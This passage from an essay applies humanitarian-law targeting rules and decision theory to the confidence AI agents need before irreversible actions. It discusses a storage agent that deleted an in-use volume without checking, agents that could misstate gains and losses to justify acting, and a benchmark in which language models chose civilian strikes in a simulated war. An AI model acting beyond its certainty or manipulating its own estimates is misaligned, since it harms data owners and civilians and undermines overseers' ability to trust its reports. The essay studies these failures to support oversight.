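| US rules of engagement in Afghanistan and Iraq | "Reasonable certainty" that the target is legitimate |
| US policy in 2013 for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields | "Near certainty" about the target, and that no non-combatants will be hurt |

These phrases don't convert into numbers. If a commander is 75% sure that a house is a command post, one lawyer may call the remaining doubt substantial and another may not. The Harvard definition is also circular for a reviewer, who is trying to find out what a reasonable attacker would have done.

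### The American reversal

The United States has not joined the Protocol, but Just Security's *Expert Q&A* on the Iran war explains that the Protocol's core targeting rules generally bind all states as customary law. Until 2023, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual denied that customary law included any presumption of civilian status. The Manual argued that a presumption might demand more certainty than combat allows and tempt fighters to hide among civilians. It still prohibited attacks based on speculation.

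The Pentagon reversed its position in July 2023. Commanders now have a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The Pentagon's general counsel, Caroline Krass, announced the change in *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023), on the Lieber Institute's blog, Articles of War.

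Michael Meier, an Army legal adviser, welcomed this in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (Articles of War, 2023) as correcting an error, and wrote that American forces already worked this way. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, who teach law at West Point, disagreed in Articles of War. They noted that the Protocol's rule applies only when there is doubt, while the new Manual makes the presumption a starting point for every attack. The two sides disagree less than this suggests, because Meier also accepts that an attacker may act with some doubt remaining.

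Brian Cox, a retired Army lawyer, made a more practical complaint in Articles of War, that the Manual does not say how much information overcomes the presumption. He would rather start from the Rome Statute, under which an attacker is guilty only if he knew that the target was civilian. That standard is precise, but it concerns guilt, and an attacker who never checked could easily escape conviction.

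The school in Minab shows a weakness in both versions of the presumption. Article 52 lists schools as an example, yet officers who trusted the old database entry may have had no doubt about the target. Under the new Manual, the same entry could count as information indicating a military objective. A presumption gives little protection unless someone asks how reliable the information is. It also depends on people who will enforce it, and Human Rights Watch (2026) accuses Pete Hegseth of weakening enforcement by replacing senior military lawyers and abolishing teams meant to limit civilian harm.

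### Certainty that varies with the stakes

Schmitt and Schauss think it is a mistake to look for one fixed threshold. In their view, the more valuable the target, the more uncertainty an attacker may accept. They express this as an inequality, which an attack must satisfy to be lawful:

value of the desired effect × probability of achieving it > value of the unintended harm × probability of causing it

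Suppose an army wants to kill an insurgent commander who is thought to be in a building. The probability of achieving the desired effect depends on the chance that he is there, the chance that the bomb kills him, and how much his death would disrupt his group. Live video of him walking in raises the chance that he is there more than an informant's report from several days ago. If a capable deputy would take over at once, the commander's death would disrupt the group little. The probability of unintended harm is the chance that the army has misidentified the target, multiplied by the chance that the strike does its damage anyway.

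Schmitt and Schauss conclude that an attack on an enemy's command system may be lawful despite a significant chance of misidentification, while the same uncertainty could rule out an attack on a low-level fighter. This fits the guidance of the International Committee of the Red Cross, under which the required certainty depends on the intelligence available, the urgency and the harm a mistake would do.

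They also warn against applying the inequality mechanically, since nobody can calculate the military value of killing a commander. This caution is sensible, but it leaves a reviewer little to check. An attacker can justify acting despite almost any level of doubt by claiming that the target was extremely valuable.

The philosopher and lawyer Adil Haque would set a minimum level of certainty. On his account, which Schmitt and Schauss summarise, an attacker must at least reasonably believe that the person is a lawful target, and the evidence for that must clearly outweigh the evidence against it. Above that minimum, the attacker must be more certain when sparing the person would be less dangerous. For example, a soldier should be reasonably convinced that three armed men are insurgents before shooting them if they pose no immediate threat, but a reasonable belief is enough if they may be about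 to kill a much larger number of people. Haque's reason is that killing an innocent person is worse than failing to stop a dangerous one.

Schmitt and Schauss reply that he is bringing philosophy into the law. That may be a fair criticism of his reading of existing law, but a company can still adopt his minimum for its own agents.

### Corn's tiers

Geoffrey Corn, an American law professor, wanted to give commanders a more definite standard. In *Targeting, Command Judgment, and a Proposed Quantum of Information Component*, he borrowed from the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which governs searches and, under *Graham v. Connor*, police use of force. American police need more evidence for a more serious intrusion. Corn proposed that attackers should likewise need a larger "quantum of information" where a mistake is more likely or would do more harm. Schmitt and Schauss describe four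 levels.

| Target | Standard |
|---|---|
| Enemy soldiers and military equipment | Reasonable suspicion |
| Objects normally used for civilian purposes | Probable cause |
| Civilians taking a direct part in hostilities | Preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not |
| Unconventional targets away from active hostilities | Something like clear and convincing proof |

A commander can learn these levels in training and a reviewer can check them afterwards, which is an advantage over an inequality without numbers. Corn returned to the problem in 2023, arguing in Articles of War that commanders who must apply a presumption "are entitled to some indication" of what rebuts it.

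Schmitt and Schauss object that fixed levels of certainty fit the law less well than case-by-case weighing. The levels can also be too permissive. Probable cause does not require American police to show that something is more likely than not, so an attacker held to that standard could bomb a house that was probably civilian. Bombing the wrong house also can't be remedied the way a mistaken search can, with an apology and payment for the damage, and police often need a judge's permission before they search.

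### The threshold formula

For decisions with a price on both outcomes, decision theory gives an exact answer. Let p be the probability that the agent is right, G the gain if it is right and L the loss if it is wrong. The expected value of acting is:

p × G − (1 − p) × L

If doing nothing is worth zero, the agent should act only when this is positive. Rearranging gives:

p > L ÷ (L + G)

In the storage example, deletion gains $200 or loses $20,000, so the threshold is 20,000 ÷ 20,200, or 99.0%. At the agent's own estimate of 95%, deleting the volume has an expected value of 0.95 × $200 − 0.05 × $20,000 = −$810. At the corrected 80%, it is −$3,840. The agent should have left the volume alone even if its estimate had been perfectly calibrated. (It could also have asked the owner, but the formula compares only deleting with doing nothing.)

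How sure the agent must be before acting depends only on the ratio of the loss if it is wrong to the gain if it is right. The threshold is 50% when the two are equal, 90% when the loss is nine times the gain, and 99.9% when it is a thousand times the gain. Supporting a claim of 99.9% certainty takes about 3,000 cases without an error, so in practice the agent usually may not act on its own estimate when the possible loss is far larger than the possible gain.

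L should be the average loss that was foreseeable at the time, including rare disasters. Suppose one in-use volume in a hundred holds the only copy of something worth $2 million, and losing any of the others would cost $20,000. The average loss is then $39,800, and the threshold rises to 99.5%. A reviewer should not replace that average with the loss that actually occurred.

Schmitt and Schauss's inequality reduces to the same formula in a simple case. If the strike is equally likely to destroy the target whether it is military or civilian, that probability cancels out. If destroying the right target is also certain to achieve the desired effect, the attacker's confidence that the target is military must exceed harm ÷ (harm + value). They offer the inequality as a way of thinking, but anyone willing to supply the two values can calculate an exact threshold from it.

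### Where the formula and the law disagree

Suppose a man walking towards a checkpoint may be carrying a bomb. Shooting him saves ten soldiers if he is, and kills one civilian if he isn't. If every life counts equally, G is 10, L is 1, and the threshold is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%, so the formula would permit the soldiers to shoot him even if he were 90% likely to be harmless.

That is hard to reconcile with a rule that gives people the benefit of the doubt. Ninety per cent doubt is surely substantial, though the British caveat about protecting troops leaves some room for argument. Haque's minimum would forbid the shot, because the evidence does not favour believing the man is an attacker.

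Proportionality applies even when there is no doubt that the attacker has identified the right target, because an accurate strike may still kill civilians nearby. It prohibits only "excessive" harm, so an attack may be lawful even if its expected harm slightly outweighs its advantage.

The larger problem is that military advantage and civilian deaths have no common unit. The ten officers in the earlier example would accept between 3 and 40 civilian deaths to destroy the same headquarters. Suppose they have found a building that may be the headquarters, and that striking it by mistake would kill ten civilians. If we measure the gain by the number of deaths each officer would accept, the strictest officer needs to be 77% sure before striking and the most permissive only 20%. The formula converts their disagreement into two precise thresholds but provides no basis for choosing between them.

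The law also forbids some acts whatever the gain. An army may not attack civilians as such, even if doing so would end the war sooner. In the formula, a large enough G can outweigh any loss. A company therefore needs a separate list of things its agents must never do, whatever the formula's result, such as inventing evidence for the police.

Finally, civilians who die in a strike usually gain nothing from it. The storage example is easier because one company receives the savings and bears the losses. If the volume belonged to a customer, the company might count only its own liability. If that were capped at $500, the threshold would be 500 ÷ 700, or 71%, and the agent's 95% confidence would seem more than sufficient. Counting the customer's full $20,000 loss restores the 99.0% threshold, but the customer still never agreed to the risk.

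### When a number replaces the weighing

American forces have used a number called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which is the expected number of civilian deaths above which a strike needs approval from a higher authority. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, cites figures that the law professor Gregory McNeal drew from leaked documents and testimony. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq the value was 30, and in Afghanistan in 2008 it was reportedly 35 for urban strikes. Approval for strikes above the cut-off went as high as the defense secretary or the president.

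A cut-off is quick to apply, makes it clear who has to approve each strike, and lets a reviewer check whether the staff followed the procedure. But it depends only on expected civilian deaths, not on the military value of the target. With a cut-off of 30, a strike expected to kill 29 civilians needs no special approval, whether the target is a major headquarters or a shed with a few rifles in it. Ten such strikes could kill 290 civilians without the defense secretary having to approve any of them. A planner whose estimate is 31 also has a reason to look for a way to lower the estimate to 29.

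The cut-off was never a legal limit. Commanders still had to judge proportionality below it, but they may stop doing so. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) cites the cut-off as an example of numbers replacing judgment in war, and she expects AI decision-support systems to speed this up. Her concern seems justified when staff treat the number as permission. The danger is much smaller when they use it only to prompt a closer review, because someone still has to judge proportionality.

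### Language models choosing targets

In October 2025 Drinkall published a benchmark of how language models choose targets in a simulated air war. He tested GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, which newer models have since replaced. In each run, one model played all six unnamed countries for 14 turns, choosing three actions per country per turn. The 30 available actions included five strikes on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Each model completed 30 runs, with ten set in each of three regions: the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

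| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

A civilian strike would break the rule of distinction if a person approved it, but a dual-use strike may be lawful. Civilian strikes were a small share of the up to 252 actions in a run, but they came in clusters. Dividing the averages by the share of runs affected gives about five civilian strikes in each run that had any, for all three models. The average expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The choice of model made more difference than the region.

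The absolute rates are less informative than the differences between models. Half the options on the menu were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and there was no human comparison group. Each casualty figure was an average of just three real incidents. The civilian category also included a commercial airport, which an air force might use in a real war.

The simulation's main limitation here is that it left out uncertain information, so a model that chose "refugee camp" had not mistaken it for a barracks. The benchmark therefore tests whether models respect a prohibition, not how sure they need to be before they strike. To measure that, a tester could offer the same target at 60%, 80%, 95% and 99% certainty and record the level at which the model starts to attack. A company could test its storage agent the same way by varying the evidence that a volume is unused.

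### Who should set the threshold

The deployer should set the confidence threshold before the agent starts work, because it chose the task and can find out how much harm mistakes would do. In war, that responsibility falls on the state and its commanders, who already issue rules of engagement. When mistakes would harm outsiders, the deployer has an incentive to set the threshold too low, so a regulator or a contract with the people at risk should limit its choice.

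A company can't price every volume in advance, but it can combine Corn's categories with the formula. For the storage agent, which gains $200 from each correct deletion, the rules might look like this.

| Type of volume | Loss if wrong | Certainty required |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary files that a script can rebuild | $1,800 | 90% |
| Ordinary team data | $20,000 | 99.0% |
| Finance data or the only copy of anything | Too uncertain to price | No deletion without the owner's approval |

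The agent still has to decide which row applies, and a reviewer can check that decision against the evidence the agent had. If the agent can't tell which row applies, it should use the stricter one.

An agent that sets its own threshold can justify almost any action, because it also supplies the values that determine the threshold. To justify deleting the volume at 95%, the storage agent would only have to value the loss at less than $3,800 instead of $20,000. Or it could keep the loss at $20,000 and value the freed space at $1,100. Either figure might look plausible in a log. Training can make this worse without any intent to deceive, because rewarding agents for finishing tasks also rewards whatever estimates let them finish. An agent may reasonably ask for a lower threshold in an emergency, but someone else should approve it.

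If the company had set the threshold at 90%, the agent would have followed its instructions, and the main finding should be against the company. If the company set no threshold, the reviewer can calculate one from the gains and losses that were foreseeable at the time.

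## Which precautions were feasible

An agent can be sure enough to act and still be at fault for skipping an easy check. In humanitarian law, the rule on doubt concerns how certain an attacker must be, and Article 57 of Additional Protocol I separately lists the precautions the attacker must take before and during an attack. A commander with good grounds for confidence may still have broken Article 57 if a drone was overhead and nobody used it to take another look.

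### The duties in Article 57

The article begins with a duty to take constant care to spare civilians in military operations generally, including movements and preparations. The other duties concern attacks. Attackers must verify the target and choose means that keep civilian harm low. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. They must also give effective advance warning of an attack that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it.

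An AI agent can do something comparable under each heading.

| Duty | What the storage agent could do |
|---|---|
| Constant care | Consider who depends on a volume at every step, even when it is only moving files or changing access |
| Verify the target | Read the log again, open the three tickets, ask the owner |
| Choose means that reduce harm | Try the clean-up on a copy of the system, or detach the volume now and erase it later |
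| Cancel when facts change | Stop if a program tries to read the volume or someone objects |
| Warn | Tell the volume's users when the deletion will happen and how to object |

A warning has to leave people time to react, so a message at 14:05 about a deletion at 14:06 would be useless. The duty to cancel requires someone to keep watching. If erasing the volume takes 20 minutes and a reporting program tries to open a file five minutes in, an agent that has moved on to the next volume won't notice.

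A gentler method can help even when verification fails, because it limits the damage from an unnoticed mistake. Suppose the agent detaches the volume for 100 days before erasing it. The wait reduces the $200 saving by $30, and if the volume is in use, the disruption costs $100 before someone complains and has it restored. At the agent's 95% estimate that the volume is unused, the expected value is 0.95 × $170 − 0.05 × $100 = $156.50, even without the owner's confirmation. A 30-day wait would be much less safe, since finance data can go unused for a whole quarter.

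### What "feasible" means

Lawyers usually define feasible as "practicable or practically possible", taking into account the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) treats a precaution as feasible if its humanitarian benefit, mainly the civilians it saves, outweighs its military burden, which may be delay, extra staff, more danger to the attacker's own troops, or a lower chance of hitting the target. Most rules of war make no exception for such burdens. A state can't argue, for example, that the ban on deliberately attacking civilian objects is too burdensome to follow.

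Lawyers disagree about much of what the comparison requires. Dill (2019) reports in *Do attackers have a legal duty of care?* that almost everyone accepts that soldiers must run some risk to verify a target, but they disagree about how much. Lawyers also disagree about whether an army has to acquire a minimum of surveillance equipment, and even whether it has to use the equipment it already has. A check is not feasible if it would certainly defeat the purpose of the attack, but the answer is less clear if it would only make success somewhat less likely. Dill imagines a rule that excuses attackers from any check that cuts the chance of success by 25% or more. They would still have to guess whether a reconnaissance flight would alert the enemy enough to have that effect.

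These factors are easier to assess for the storage agent. Its sensors are the tools and permissions it has, and the deployer is responsible for any it lacks. The agent faces no personal risk, although waiting might harm the company. If the disk were about to fill up and crash the sales system, waiting an hour for the owner could be expensive. The agent would then have to consider whether it could clear some temporary files first.

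### What a check is worth

The storage example shows why the duty to take precautions is separate from the threshold. Asking the owner costs $20 and gives a certain answer, so the expected value of asking is p × $180 − (1 − p) × $20, where p is the probability that the volume is unused. Leaving the volume alone is worth $0 whether or not it is in use.

| Probability that the volume is unused | Delete without asking | Ask first |
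|---|---|---|
| 95% | −$810 | $170 |
| 99.5% | $99 | $179 |
| 99.95% | $190 | $180 |

At 95% certainty, the agent is below the 99.0% threshold and should not delete the volume on its own judgment. At 99.5%, deleting makes money on average, but asking first makes $80 more. An agent that deletes at 99.5% without asking has therefore met the required certainty but failed to take a feasible precaution.

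The general rule is that a check is worth making when the expected loss it prevents exceeds its cost. For an agent that would otherwise act, this means:

(1 − p) × d × L > c

Here L is the loss from a mistake, d is the share of mistakes the check would catch, and c is the cost of the check. The owner always knows the answer, so d is 1, and asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above $20 ÷ $20,000, or 0.1%. The agent may skip the question only if it is more than 99.9% sure that the volume is unused. If the agent would otherwise leave the volume alone, the possible loss is the money that deleting it would have saved, and asking is worthwhile if the volume has more than a 10% chance of being unused.

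An imperfect check can be worth making if it is cheap. Suppose the tickets mention half of all the volumes in use. If the agent is 99.5% sure that a volume is unused, opening the tickets prevents an expected loss of 0.005 × 0.5 × $20,000 = $50 and costs a fraction of a cent in computing. If the tickets don't mention the volume, the remaining doubt is about 0.25%, and asking the owner would still prevent an expected loss of about $50 at a cost of $20. Once the owner has answered, no doubt remains and the agent can stop checking.

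d can fall if the agent overuses a check. An owner will probably read two questions a month but may approve forty a day without reading them. The rule is less exact in war, but it still helps in lopsided cases, such as when the attacker would lose nothing by waiting an hour for a fresh image.

### Whether attackers owe a duty of care

Dill thinks Article 57 falls short of a general duty of care like the one in negligence law, and that reading its words "constant care" that way is contestable. Such a duty would require an attacker to take every step that a reasonable observer considers *sufficient* to ensure the target is not civilian, and to hold fire if that observer would still not be confident. Article 57 requires the steps that are *feasible*, which may not be enough.

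A duty to verify and a duty of care lead to different results when every feasible check leaves serious doubt. Suppose the volume's owner has left the company, the tickets contain nothing relevant, and the agent is still only 95% sure. It has complied with the equivalent of Article 57's duty to verify, because it has checked all it can. But a duty of care would forbid the deletion, and so does the threshold. An agent that is 99.5% sure and deletes without asking has arguably done enough to be confident, but it has omitted a feasible step. Dill accepts that an attacker like this could satisfy a duty of care and still breach Article 57, although she thinks this will seldom matter unless the target turns out to be civilian. It matters more with an agent, which may repeat the omission thousands of times.

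Dill is torn about whether the law *should* impose a duty of care. Checking is often dangerous for the attacker and mainly benefits enemy civilians, so attackers are tempted to check too little, and without such a duty the law protects civilians poorly. But she thinks it is too much to ask a frightened, exhausted soldier, who has little information and is under orders, to work out what a reasonable observer would consider sufficient.

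Most of those excuses do not apply to an agent doing civilian work, so its deployer can reasonably set a stricter standard than Article 57. That standard would require the agent to make every worthwhile check and also forbid it to act below the threshold.

### Verifying a target that software has proposed

Lawyers who write about AI decision-support systems have mostly concentrated on whether the person who approves the target has enough time or trusts the machine too much. Wolf looks for precautions at other points, arguing that the duty to verify covers every stage at which a mistake could lead to an attack on civilians. In his example, planners carefully establish that a factory is military, but their care is wasted because they order the pilots to fly too high to tell it from similar civilian factories.

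Wolf illustrates the stages with two Israeli systems that +972 Magazine described in April 2024. According to the magazine, a system called Lavender rated most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Anyone above a set rating became a proposed target, and the operator checked only that the person was male. A second system, "Where's Daddy?", reported when the target arrived home. The facts are disputed, and Israel has pointed to the wider process its forces use to verify targets. Wolf says he does not assume that the army used the systems as reported.

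His stages are as follows.

1. Someone decides which groups of people or objects are lawful targets. Wolf finds little sign that states want AI to do this, so the usual precautions apply.
2. The army chooses a method for sorting people into targets and non-targets. If a slower method without AI makes fewer mistakes, choosing it is a possible precaution. Wolf sees no reason why software must always be the less accurate option.
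3. It chooses the signs by which to recognise a target. A uniform is a good one. Without uniforms, a system may combine weak signs, such as changing phones often or sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant.
4. The software proposes targets and a person confirms or rejects them.
5. The army identifies and locates the target, which means establishing that the man at this address is the man on the list.

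Civilian agents can also fail at the last stage. The storage agent might correctly establish that one volume is unused and then delete another with a similar name.

Most of Wolf's new suggestions concern the third stage. The first precaution is to measure how often the chosen signs point to the wrong person, because without that rate nobody can judge whether an improvement is worth making. If 20 in 100 proposed targets are civilians, halving the error rate spares 10 people in every 100. If only 1 in 100 is a civilian, halving it spares 1 person in every 200, and a long delay is harder to justify.

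The army also has to decide how many signs are enough. In another of Wolf's examples, 99% of people who show every sign are real targets, but only half of the real targets show every sign. If the army required only 90% of the signs, it would find more real targets but also mistake more civilians for targets. Wolf leaves it to the commander to quantify and balance these effects.

Wolf uses the phrase "rate of false positives" for two different quantities, so a reviewer should be careful with it. It can mean the share of civilians whom the system flags, or the share of flagged people who are civilians. Suppose a city has 10,000 fighters and a million civilians, and a system flags every fighter and 1% of the civilians. The first rate is only 1%, but the second is 50%, because 10,000 of the 20,000 people flagged are civilians. An operator approving names from the list needs the second rate.

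At the fourth stage, the operator can ask whether a proposal looks right or apply a test the software has not used. The reported check on Lavender's targets was a test the software had not used. It could catch women flagged by mistake, but no male civilians. Asking whether the proposal looks right could catch some of those men, if the operator had time, training and access to the underlying data. Wolf also warns that operators can introduce errors, particularly when they trust the machine too much.

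He assesses the reported attacks on people at home mainly under the duty to choose means that reduce harm, because striking a man among his family seems to maximise the number of other people killed. For verification, the question is how often the software wrongly reports that someone is at home.

### Whether agents ask when they should

Asking a person is often the best precaution an agent has, so it matters whether agents recognise when to ask. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested five models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, on simulated shopping and household chores. He made half of the tasks unclear by removing details such as the colour of a product or where to put a mug. The agents could ask for clarification, and they received the full instruction if the task really was unclear.

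In the simplest version, the agent gave one score for its confidence in each action. In Matsnev's version, it first gave a separate score for how incomplete the request was. If that score reached 0.5, the agent had to ask for clarification. The table shows his results averaged over the five models. F1 combines the two percentages into one score, where 1 is the best.

| Task and prompt | Unclear tasks on which the agent asked | Tasks it asked about that were unclear | F1 |
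|---|---|---|---|
| Chores, one score | 34% | 72% | 0.39 |
| Chores, separate scores | 70% | 71% | 0.68 |
| Shopping, one score | 14% | 26% | 0.18 |
| Shopping, separate scores | 48% | 45% | 0.46 |

On the chores, the separate score doubled the share of unclear tasks that the agents caught, with almost no loss of accuracy. The shopping results were still poor after the improvement. Since half the tasks were unclear, an agent that asked at random would have been right about half the time. GPT-5.1 asked on about one in ten of the unclear shopping tasks, while GLM-4.7 asked on 83% of them.

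The extra instructions also lowered the average success rate across all the models and five sets of tasks, from 28.6% to 27.0%. DeepSeek's success rate on the chores fell much further, from 54% to 23%. On tasks where only the simpler version succeeded, Matsnev found that agents spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on the task. The agents also remained overconfident with every prompt he tried.

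These models date from around the end of 2025, and Matsnev created the gaps artificially. A more important limitation is that he tested whether agents notice a vague request, while the storage agent had a clear enough instruction but lacked a fact about the volume. An agent could get very good at asking which colour of shirt to buy and still delete the quarterly data. For irreversible steps, a deployer would do better to require a question every time than to let the agent decide when to ask.

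### Speed as a reason for more checks, or fewer

Software can read in a minute what would take an analyst a week, so more of the checks it can do alone are now feasible, and Article 57 therefore requires more of them. If opening a ticket costs a hundredth of a cent, the agent should open it even when it is 99.99% sure. But the owner still takes an hour to reply, and a satellite still has to pass overhead. An agent that handles fifty times as many volumes may also send the owners fifty times as many questions, which can make human review scarcer.

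Armed forces more often cite speed as a reason they cannot check. Britain tested a targeting system called ASGARD in Estonia in 2025 and presented it as a way to cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. The Pentagon's AI chief, Stanley (2026), told Congress that its systems had reduced the time needed to coordinate targeting in the Middle East. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, David Deptula, a retired American general, doubts that a targeting system designed for fighting insurgents would suit the pace and scale of a war with China. If the enemy is launching hundreds of missiles, there may not be time to spend an hour on each target.

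Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks in June, replies that a party cannot create its own time pressure and then use it as an excuse. Feasibility depends on the circumstances, but the concept is "not infinitely elastic". If an army chooses an AI system that leaves less time for verification, it is still responsible for the checks it has no time to make.

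This is a good answer to one weakness in Wolf's approach. He treats reviewing fewer targets with the same staff as a military disadvantage, so an army could buy software that produces targets faster, then cite the speed lost by checking them as a reason not to check. But the answer goes too far if it covers every pace an army has chosen, because most attackers choose when to attack and may have good reasons to hurry. The treaty has no rule on whether time pressure an army creates for itself counts.

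A reviewer can learn more by asking what would have been lost by waiting. Waiting an hour to strike a missile launcher that is about to fire could lead to many deaths. Waiting a day to strike a building that has stood in the same place for years, such as the school in Minab, would usually make very little difference. An army that plans 1,000 strikes for one day has chosen that number, and could plan 500 or bring in more analysts. If the storage agent's $200 saving accrues over a year, a day's delay costs about 55 cents. If the company still gave the agent only ten minutes, the reviewer should judge the agent by what it did in that time and the company by the deadline it set.

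### Human approval as a precaution

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US Congress, held a hearing on military AI in Washington. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control. According to a Russian summary of the report, Lenta.ru's *Конгрессу США рассказали об опасном аспекте развития ИИ* (2026), it concludes that the growing problem is whether the person who decides has the time, information and authority to make a meaningful choice.

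An army can test whether human approval works as a check by planting known errors in the list of proposed targets during an exercise and counting how many the operators reject. If they approve 19 out of 20 of the errors, human approval catches about 5% of mistakes. A company can run the same test on the employees who approve its AI agents' deletions.

Members of both parties in Congress have proposed a more specific precaution. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a bill that would, for five years, require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. Missile defence would be exempt, which makes sense because a defender may have only seconds to respond. But a non-AI source may not be independent. If a program proposes a building as a target because an old database lists it as military, looking the building up in the same database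 adds nothing. A recent photograph would be an independent check, even if another program analysed it.

*Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, November 2026) proposes questions for lawmakers to put to Defense Department officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. The most useful answers would include figures that an assurance that a human is always involved would leave out, such as how many minutes an operator has for each target and how many proposals operators reject.

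### When not using AI is the failure

Article 57 can also count against people who leave a useful AI tool switched off. An April 2026 article on Just Security calls software that recognises protected emblems, such as the red cross, a feasible precaution that militaries have ignored. It cites several strikes on civilians. One in Kabul in 2021 killed ten people, including an aid worker who had loaded water jugs into his car. Another was an Israeli strike on a visibly marked World Central Kitchen convoy in 2024. Software that looks for markings might have helped with the convoy, but it would not have helped in Kabul, where the water jugs were in an ordinary car.

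It is unsettled whether the law requires such a tool, because lawyers disagree about the duty to use existing equipment. Wolf quotes a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal. The committee thought commanders must direct their forces to use "available technical means" to identify targets properly. This was advice to a prosecutor, not a court's judgment, but it fits the purpose of Article 57. If an army must use its binoculars, it should presumably have to use better software too.

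The tool has to be available to the people making the decision, and tests have to show that it finds mistakes they would otherwise miss. Human Rights Watch complains that armies are adopting AI faster than they can test it, and nobody should be faulted for not trusting an untested program. But a program that can only trigger a second look needs less evidence than one that proposes targets. Suppose an air force plans 1,000 strikes, ten of which would hit a marked hospital or ambulance by mistake. An emblem detector catches six of these and raises 50 false alarms. Staff have to look again at 56 targets to prevent six mistaken strikes, and that extra checking would be hard to refuse when the targets are fixed and there is no hurry. The benefit would shrink if staff checked targets less carefully because the detector had raised no alarm.

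The same reasoning applies to people in civilian work. If an administrator deletes a volume by hand without first using the company's tested AI search tool, which would have found the three tickets in seconds, that failure is as hard to defend as the agent's failure to open the tickets.

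## How to keep the known outcome from distorting the verdict

Reviewers of the storage agent's decision usually already know that the volume held the data for the quarterly report, and this can distort their verdict in two ways. Hindsight bias makes an event look more predictable than it was. It can lead a reviewer to decide that 80 quiet days obviously pointed to quarterly data, and that the risk must have been far above the agent's estimate of 5%. Outcome bias makes a decision look worse because it ended badly. A reviewer may accept that the risk was only 5% and still mark the agent down because the volume turned out to be in use.

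Research on hindsight bias began with Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 paper that a medical journal reprinted in 2003. Volunteers read accounts of historical events, each with four possible endings. Some estimated the chance of each ending without being told what had happened. Others were told that one ending was true, whether or not it was, and estimated how likely it would have seemed beforehand. This second group gave a higher probability to whichever ending they had been told, and they were largely unaware of its influence. Gordon (2014), in *Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field*, adds that the effect persisted when Fischhoff told people to answer as if they didn't know the ending.

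Baron and Hershey (1988) isolated outcome bias by giving people the odds as well as the result. In one of their cases, a doctor goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. People who learned the patient had died judged the decision more harshly than people who learned he had survived, although both groups knew about the 8% risk.

Gordon cites two analyses of earlier experiments, which put the average size of hindsight bias between small and medium. But even a small shift can change a verdict that depends on a threshold. If the agent had to be 99.0% sure, a reviewer who puts the risk at 0.8% will pass it, and one whose estimate hindsight has raised to 1.3% will fail it. There is also some evidence that the bias is stronger when the outcome is bad or surprising, and most reviews concern outcomes that are both.

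### Whether expertise protects a reviewer

Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law*, tested whether people can ignore outcomes, as the law requires investigators to do. They gave written cases about military decisions to laypeople, legal experts and people with field experience, and examined how much the outcome, especially harm to civilians, influenced their verdicts. The outcome generally did influence them, though expertise reduced the effect somewhat. People who had made operational decisions may have been less prone to this bias than the lawyers, which is a reason to have at least one of them on a review panel.

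Experienced people are still far from immune to outcome bias, though. In *Either a medal or a corporal*, Israeli officers evaluated four versions of one military case. The decision-maker either obeyed his orders or disobeyed them to do what was appropriate, and he either succeeded or failed. The officers considered the successful decisions more justified and thought they came from a better decision process, although nothing else in the story had changed. *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* (Dolan, 2024) reports a similar result for experienced pilots judging simulated flights. Both results are consistent with Broude and Levy, because experienced people can be biased and still be less biased than everyone else.

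Studies of professional judges conflict. In 2001 Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich published experiments with 167 American federal magistrate judges. In one, the judges read about a prisoner's appeal, learned one of three possible results, and said which result had been the most likely beforehand. They tended to choose the one they had just heard. Ten years later the same researchers reported on about 900 judges who had to decide whether police had probable cause for a search. Judges who knew that the search had turned up evidence ruled much the same as those deciding before a search.

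The difference may arise because the magistrates had to make a bare prediction, for which the law offers no method, while judges deciding probable cause have a large body of case law about which facts count. A judge who works through those facts has less need to rely on an overall impression. If that is the explanation, a reviewer with a detailed standard should do better than one who only asks whether the agent was careless.

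### What reduced the bias in ten experiments

The most useful evidence on remedies comes from Kneer and Skoczeń's *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, which reports ten experiments with 2,043 participants. In the main story, a strawberry farmer houses her workers near a river that flooded two years earlier. She has paid for flood protection in previous years, but this year she expects no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens. In one version the river stays low, and in the other a sudden downpour floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children.

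Participants who read about the deaths thought that a flood had been more likely and that the farmer was more negligent and more to blame. Kneer and Skoczeń then tried several ways to reduce the difference between the two groups. The table shows that difference in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| What participants did | Chance of a flood | Negligence | Blame | Punishment |
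|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read one ending | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Estimated the chance before reading the ending | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
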